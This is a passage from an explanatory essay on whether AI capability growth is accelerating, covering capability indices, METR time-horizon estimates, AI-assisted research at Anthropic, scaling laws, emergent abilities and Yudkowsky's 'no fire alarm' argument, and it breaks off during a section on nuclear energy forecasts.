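WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and gives the model no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The series also contains only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

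### The size of the 2024 jump in years

The best ECI score was 130.0 in June 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 135.9 in September, and the full version, o1, reached 142.7 in December. Before these models, the index had been rising by about 8 points a year, so the trend predicted 132 for September and 134 for December. The discontinuities are:

o1-preview: (135.9 − 132) ÷ 8 = 0.5 years

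o1: (142.7 − 134) ÷ 8 = 1.1 years

o1's lead over the June trend includes the lead o1-preview already had. If the prediction for December starts from o1-preview's record, o1 is only 0.6 years ahead. As with AlphaGo, the choice of baseline makes a large difference. If earlier progress had been 4 points a year, o1 would have been 2.7 years ahead of the June trend. At 16 points a year, it would have been less than four months ahead.

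None of these figures is close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. At 8 points a year, a model would have to gain 80 points in one step to qualify, four times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. AI Impacts chose its threshold for records that often cover a century or more. Epoch AI's series starts only in March 2022, and in a four-year record the threshold would exclude almost any jump that matters to someone planning three years ahead. A better threshold would compare the jump with the ordinary errors of short forecasts, as Farmer and Lafond's method does for costs, but the ECI has too few records from before September 2024 to estimate those errors.

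### METR's doubling times

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. It later examined nine other benchmarks, covering fields such as scientific reasoning, robotics and self-driving, and METR's *Featured Research* page describes their rates of improvement as generally similar. In January 2026 METR published a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. The doubling time in the new data was 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards.

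A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, one that doubles every 131 days grows about 7-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10-fold a year, up from 3-fold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to the growing share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning, and predicts that the pace will slow once that share is large.

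In March 2026 METR corrected an error, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is only about a month of progress. A shortage of hard tasks has caused a bigger problem, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the point where the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which Understanding AI says made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

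METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's task set contained only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just under five hours, so the apparent gain is 1.3 doublings, while the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings. METR therefore considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

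The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. If an analyst changes the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, the estimate falls by about a quarter. This happens because the curve has only one slope for tasks of all lengths. With no failures on short tasks, the best fit is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

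### Surges on single tasks

A steadily rising index can hide abrupt changes in individual tasks. In METR's formula, success at a task of fixed length rises from 10 to 90 percent over 4.4 ÷ *a* doublings of the horizon, where *a* is the slope. If *a* is 1, this rise takes about 31 months when the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 13 months when it doubles every 89 days. If *a* is 0.25, it takes about ten years at the slower pace. A worker whose job consists of such tasks would therefore need to know the slope as well as the doubling time.

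MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) contrasts "crashing waves", in which AI goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years, with a "rising tide", in which success increases gradually. The researchers examined thousands of real-world tasks and found that AI was improving quickly but mostly smoothly, with surges the exception.

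This result need not conflict with METR's. Most of METR's tasks are well-defined software work, whereas a single ordinary task may include both easy and difficult cases. For example, AI systems might be able to write standard leases years before unusual ones. Their average success at writing contracts would then rise slowly, even if their success on each kind of contract rose suddenly.

### The objection that capability has no natural scale

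All these calculations assume that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. That is true of a thermometer, but much less clear for an AI index. The ECI formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50 to 73, or from 73 to 88. Other formulas can fit the data about as well and rank the models in the same order, but give different distances between them.

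Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are a real unit, but ability may not be proportional to minutes. The estimated horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability is proportional to minutes, this one version brought more progress than the entire earlier history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is an above-average step in a long series. Studies of people support the logarithmic scale, because the times that different people need for the same task usually vary by multiples.

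Around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, researchers also released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks do. An index that gives more weight to what new models do best may show general ability rising faster than it did. METR's measure may have a similar problem because its tasks come mostly from two collections. The easiest quarter or so are mostly very short software actions from one collection, the rest are mainly longer tasks from the other, and progress seems to accelerate at about the point where models finish the first. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't separate models sharply and isn't split in this way, showed no acceleration. The agreement between Epoch AI's other three measures could therefore partly reflect a shared flaw.

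Defenders of the indices can answer some of these objections. Changing the formula moves individual models up or down but leaves the broad shape of the ECI series much the same. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create a sharp bend at one date. For the 2024 break to be an artefact, there would have to be an abrupt change in the tests at exactly that point. Researchers could check for one by giving old and new models a fixed set of questions with similar discrimination. Epoch AI's mathematics index partly does this because it uses individual questions, but only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024.

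Another reply is to use measures that depend only on how the models rank. For instance, the time until conventional models matched o1-preview would be the same on any scale that ranks models correctly. Sempere measured the *Great Eastern*'s lead this way.

Revenue is another measure with a natural unit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if each company's had stayed constant. For example, if one company earns 90 units and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in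 the third. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt a product, so it is at best an indirect measure of what the models can do.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI systems that help build their successors could cause a lasting change in the rate of progress. Anthropic, which has published the most figures on this, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per person per day as before AI assistance. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

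Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that coding assistants more than doubled each researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. The result is sensitive to such assumptions. In a simplified model where research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power *s*, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*s*, which is 2.8 if *s* is a half, 2 if it is a third, and 1.5 if it is a fifth. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

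Workers' own estimates vary even more. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR saw reasons to doubt gains that large. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

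Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows that even a fourfold gain would be a strong claim. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if all its technical employees could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The piece calls this very unlikely.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure speed, since people may spend much of the time they save checking the results. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a more direct estimate, a speed-up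 of at least 1.5 times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Most of that comparison period came after the first reasoning models, so this speedup would add to much of the acceleration Epoch AI found.

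The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After a year at that pace, the company was about 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, with a range of 0.5 to 1.8 years based on the same interval.

A one-time jump could have produced the same lead. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was more than six months ahead of trend. The article suggested that the model might have used an unusual amount of compute, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimate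 from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, so the most recent part of the trend depends on results that outsiders can't check.

The estimate also varied with the choices made in the analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration comes from that error in the baseline.

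METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 percent is a share of the extra speed, progress without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

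Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about some of the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

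Anthropic's own reports show how much outsiders can miss. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

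A doubled rate does not show that the process will feed itself, because the feedback equation requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the last, and one change of rate is too little data to reveal that pattern. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed an economic model of when this kind of feedback becomes self-sustaining (July 2026). In its assessment, METR found no clear evidence that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in the finding.

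## Scaling experiments and abilities that appear abruptly

Most of the records so far reflect several causes, because each new AI system differs from the last in size, data and method. In a scaling experiment, researchers train a series of models with the same method, vary their size or the amount of training data, and measure how the results change.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the amount of text, the compute and the number of parameters, which are a model's adjustable numbers. When the other factors did not hold the model back, loss fell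 as a power of compute:

*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is compute in petaflop-days, each about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and *C*₀ is about 310 million. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 7.0 to 9.4 to 12.1 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

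Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of a break at the upper end. Kaplan and colleagues expected them to flatten eventually, since loss cannot reach zero.

A scaling curve can be very regular even when the models behind it make poor use of their compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should each grow about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model called Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Extrapolating from Kaplan's curve would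 therefore have underestimated what the same compute could achieve.

Small experiments can also hide a regular trend. Before each run, researchers choose settings such as how strongly the model adjusts its parameters after an error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. A law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so irregular results from small models may reflect poor tuning. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extrapolate it.

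### Emergent abilities

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not what most users want from a model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it but larger ones had it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The table gives some of their examples, with the smallest model in each family that showed the ability.

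| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
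| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

When GPT-3 failed at the last task, its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much compute.

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Another group soon got a model with 11 billion parameters to follow written instructions, an ability that had at first seemed to require 68 billion.

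An ability that appears abruptly as compute increases may still develop gradually over time. If developers used four times as much compute every year, an improvement in performance that required ten times as much compute would take about 20 months. But developers train models in only a few sizes, and the gaps between them can be large. Of the four GPT-3 models that outside researchers could test in early 2023, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

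### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
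|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As in the earlier example of a 100-step task, a fairly small gain in accuracy on each part, here from 0.80 to 0.95, makes fully correct answers go from rare to common. A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per digit has a 91 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it appears to have no ability. Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

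They tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of complete answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 percent of the claims involved one of two scoring rules. One rule gave credit only for an exact answer, and the other only for ranking the correct option first. Finally, they produced artificial jumps in image recognition by requiring a program to label several images correctly in a row.

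The 92 percent figure describes how researchers scored the tasks. It does not show that all of those jumps would disappear under a different scoring rule, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models might still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they pointed out that some of their examples were classification tasks, which do not require a long answer.

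A more practical reply is that users often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct does not reach the right account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For these users, the strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, is the right one, and the jump is a real change in usefulness even if the underlying skill rose smoothly.

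The scoring objection is therefore stronger as an argument about prediction. Someone who knew the accuracy per digit could have forecast the jump. But such a forecast requires knowing which underlying quantity to measure, which is easy for addition and much harder for other tasks. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not predict from this when accuracy would start to rise.

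### Thresholds in loss

Model size became a less useful guide to ability as training improved. By 2024, a 13-billion-parameter model from the later LLaMA family could beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared abilities with loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

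On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two large exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Past that threshold, their scores climbed gradually, with no clear jump in level.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring method explained the pattern. On the two exams, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount, and found the same threshold. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved even before the threshold, but they argued that this did not necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task. They reported no such check for the word problems, so strict scoring may still explain part of the pattern there.

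If loss falls smoothly with compute, researchers who know the loss at which an ability appears can forecast how much compute it will take to get there. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, going from a loss of 2.3 to 2.2 takes about 2.4 times as much compute. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text, this way of dividing it into tokens and this type of model. Researchers also have to find the threshold for each task first, usually by training a model that crosses it.

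### The effect of random seeds

Two models with the same size, data and settings can turn out differently if they have different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Large models are expensive to train, so developers usually train only one at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into one group that had learned to handle longer numbers and another that mostly failed.

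Above a minimum size, the share of successful models rose gradually. As a simplified example, suppose that a successful model scores 90 percent and a failed one scores 0, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score rises evenly from 9 to 81 percent. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 0 or 90, so the results jump at a point that depends partly on luck.

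Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in language models. They reset part of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 different ways and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the data, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent all 80 scored at least about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large reliably reached that level when questions made up only 10 percent of the data. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the only cause.

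This result supports part of each side's case. Individual models either learn the skill or fail to learn it, but the probability of learning it can change smoothly. But nobody has run 80 copies of the largest models, and resetting part of a small model is an imperfect substitute, so it remains unclear how much luck affects the abilities of leading systems.

### Abrupt change within one training run

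The clearest sudden changes happen while a single model is training, as when a language model forms induction heads. An induction head is a part of the model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", for example, the induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction the next time "Mr" appears. This helps the model learn from the text it is given without changing its parameters.

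Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form within a short window of training, when the model also gets better at using earlier text. This shift did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when they trained small models on different text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that, in a simplified task, the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

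A model's overall loss can hide abrupt changes in particular skills because it averages over a huge number of predictions. After induction heads form, the model predicts repeated sequences better but does worse when a repeated word is followed by something new. A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with many such changes.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, describe a more delayed change. They trained networks on small sets of problems generated by simple rules. A network could memorise its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones, then reach perfect accuracy on the new ones after much more training, which the researchers called "grokking". Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the rule-based problems where it had first appeared. The delay therefore depends on how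 researchers set up the training.

Later work has found sharp changes in measures that do not use all-or-nothing scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, and leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

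Even if a skill appears within a few hours of training, every model that outsiders can test may already have it. The public record shows a sudden jump only if one release lacks the skill and the next has it.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure abilities that are still too weak to show up in ordinary scores. One method, PassUntil, has a model try each problem until it succeeds. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this makes the chance of solving individual problems predictable from small models. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 20 attempts will all fail 98 percent of the time, but PassUntil will reach a success after about a thousand attempts on average. Hard problems therefore require a great deal of computation. Another method gives small models extra training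 on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and extrapolates from those results.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of the solution instead. They might show the first half of a worked answer, hide some of its words, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Small models then score above zero, and the researchers can see how accuracy depends on both compute and help. Leaving out the lowest and highest possible scores, their formula is:

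accuracy = *σ*(*b*₁ × log₁₀ *C* + *b*₂ × *H* + *b*₃)

Here *σ* is the S-shaped curve used in the capability indices, *C* is training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the three constants come from the data. If *b*₁ is 2 and *b*₂ is 6, for instance, raising *H* from 0 to 1 has the same effect as multiplying compute by a thousand. The researchers set *H* to zero to predict how a large model will do without help.

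They tested this on a series of models that differed in compute by a factor of more than 30,000. Without help, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved almost no school-level mathematics problems. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

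This is good evidence that at least some emergent abilities are predictable. However, the large models already existed, so van Adrichem and colleagues were not forecasting an unknown result. Random variation also affected the accuracy of their predictions. The best version of their method had an average error of 3.3 points when they averaged several seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original runs. The method also needs a benchmark with worked solutions, so someone must already have thought of the ability and written a test for it.

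Forecasts for ordinary benchmarks remain unreliable. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve predictably with scale. They add that careful scoring removes some, but not all, of the irregularity.

### Predictions apply to one method at a time

A scaling law describes what happens when developers scale up an existing method, so it can't predict when someone will find a better one. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues implies that a new technique that made training ten times more efficient would immediately cut loss by 11 percent at the same compute. A chart of loss against compute would show a sudden drop between the old method and the new one, even though the curve for each was smooth. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, were this kind of change in method.

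Small experiments can help researchers choose between methods they already know. Lourie and colleagues used them to compare two places to put a standard component of a language model, and found that one worked better as models grew. But a method's value can depend on scale. Wei and colleagues describe a technique for teaching models to follow instructions. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only at around 68 billion. A laboratory that tested it only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

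## The argument that breakthroughs give outsiders no warning

Scaling experiments predict how a known method will perform, but not when someone will find a new one. In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people outside the leading project will get no clear warning of the most important advance, AGI itself. He was answering researchers who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and implicitly planned to start work on its safety once it was near. Yudkowsky thinks no event will show them when to start.

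### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky's first premise is that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who build them. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as it does two years before. He doesn't claim that a forecast of fifty years means a breakthrough is near.

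A simple model of a breakthrough that comes without warning is rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the winning roll, because past failures don't affect the next attempt. Suppose instead that a technology needs ten steps of about two years each, and that outsiders can see when each one is finished. The expected wait starts at 20 years but drops to two when one step remains. Outsiders therefore get a warning only if they can count the remaining steps. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, because after each breakthrough in AI nobody will know how many more are needed to reach AGI.

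The second premise is that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge in a field, not the average. Fermi knew how to build his reactor three months before it ran, while a physicist outside the project might still have thought nuclear power was fifty years away. An ordinary expert's sense that a problem is unsolved is therefore weak evidence about when it will be solved.

Third, tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is hard with current tools, so their work will still feel difficult when a breakthrough is close.

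He also suspects that confident long-range forecasts are not based on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively replied. Their examples were a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent on the schemas. The prediction about Winograd schemas seems to have narrowly held, since programs reached about 90 percent in 2019.

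The last premise is about social pressure. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge, meaning everyone knows about the danger and knows that the others know. People can then leave without looking foolish. He expects no such moment for AI, because people can always explain a new result away. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence. Prominent researchers have said they would take AGI seriously once they could see how to build it with current tools, but by then it would be almost finished.

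The first three premises imply that outsiders can't predict when a breakthrough will come. The last implies that they won't act together even if some of them have good evidence. Either conclusion could be true without the other. Yudkowsky also allows for short-range forecasts, saying that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon".

### The smoke-filled room

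Yudkowsky's evidence about social pressure is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. If people in groups of three had acted independently at the same rate, the share of groups with at least one report would have been:

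1 − 0.25³ = 98 percent

Only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent, reported the smoke. Eight groups is a small sample, but even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from about 9 to 76 percent, is far below 98 percent. Among students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 percent reported it.

The reason for the difference is less certain. Yudkowsky thinks people hide their alarm to avoid embarrassment and then mistake one another's calm for evidence of safety. But Grace (2021) points out in a reply to him that students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been unwilling to admit their fear, or unaware of it. Grace adds that a group might have good reason to be calmer than one person,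 because it combines several people's judgements, and that in this case there was no fire.

A reader of *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of Grace's reply, searched briefly for replications of the original study and found none. Grace describes a filmed rerun in which a real fire alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed seated. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled study, but it suggests that an actual fire alarm doesn't reliably overcome the effect that Yudkowsky expects it to overcome.

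Latané and Steve Nida reviewed related experiments in 1981. Groups were less likely than a person alone to produce a helper when bystanders could see and hear one another, but more likely when they couldn't. In the second case, someone helped in an estimated 89 percent of groups, compared with 82 percent of people alone. Latané and Nida had put the figure for people alone at 84 percent and found no significant difference, but a later recalculation corrected it and found that the difference was significant. Real emergencies can also turn out differently. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually intervened in violent conflicts and that someone was more likely to help in busier places.

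AI researchers see one another's public calm, so the same mechanism could affect them. But an experiment lasting a few minutes is weak evidence about a decades-long debate in which people can gather information and change their minds.

### What outsiders could know about flight

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and said he had avoided predictions ever since. He made the 1901 remark after a disappointing summer in which the brothers' glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control.

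Outsiders could have followed much of this work. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, published his measurements of wings in 1889 and made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Octave Chanute, an American engineer, collected the results of many experimenters in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). At his invitation, Wilbur explained the 1901 trials to engineers in Chicago, who published the lecture that December. In April 1903 Chanute told an audience in Paris about the brothers' successful glides. By then, a well-informed reader knew that controlled gliding was possible and that car makers were building lighter engines. That reader had good reason to expect powered flight much sooner than in fifty years, though not enough information to predict a date.

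Few people drew that conclusion. In October 1903, ten weeks before the Wrights flew, a flying machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac, and the New York Times suggested that success might take one to ten million years.

Many people remained unaware of the Wright brothers' achievement for years, partly because they ignored public reports. Amos Root, a beekeeper, watched Wilbur fly a full circle in September 1904 and described it in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, in January 1905. A year later, *Scientific American* still doubted that the brothers had made the long flights they claimed. The Wrights also withheld the best evidence. After flying 24 miles in October 1905, they stopped flying for two and a half years and refused to demonstrate the machine until they had a buyer.

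### What outsiders could know about nuclear energy

According to The Times of 12 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford used the word "moonshine" about getting energy by bombarding atoms with particles to transform them. He was right about that method, which on average used more energy than it released. Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was talking about net energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but nobody knew about fission until December 1938.

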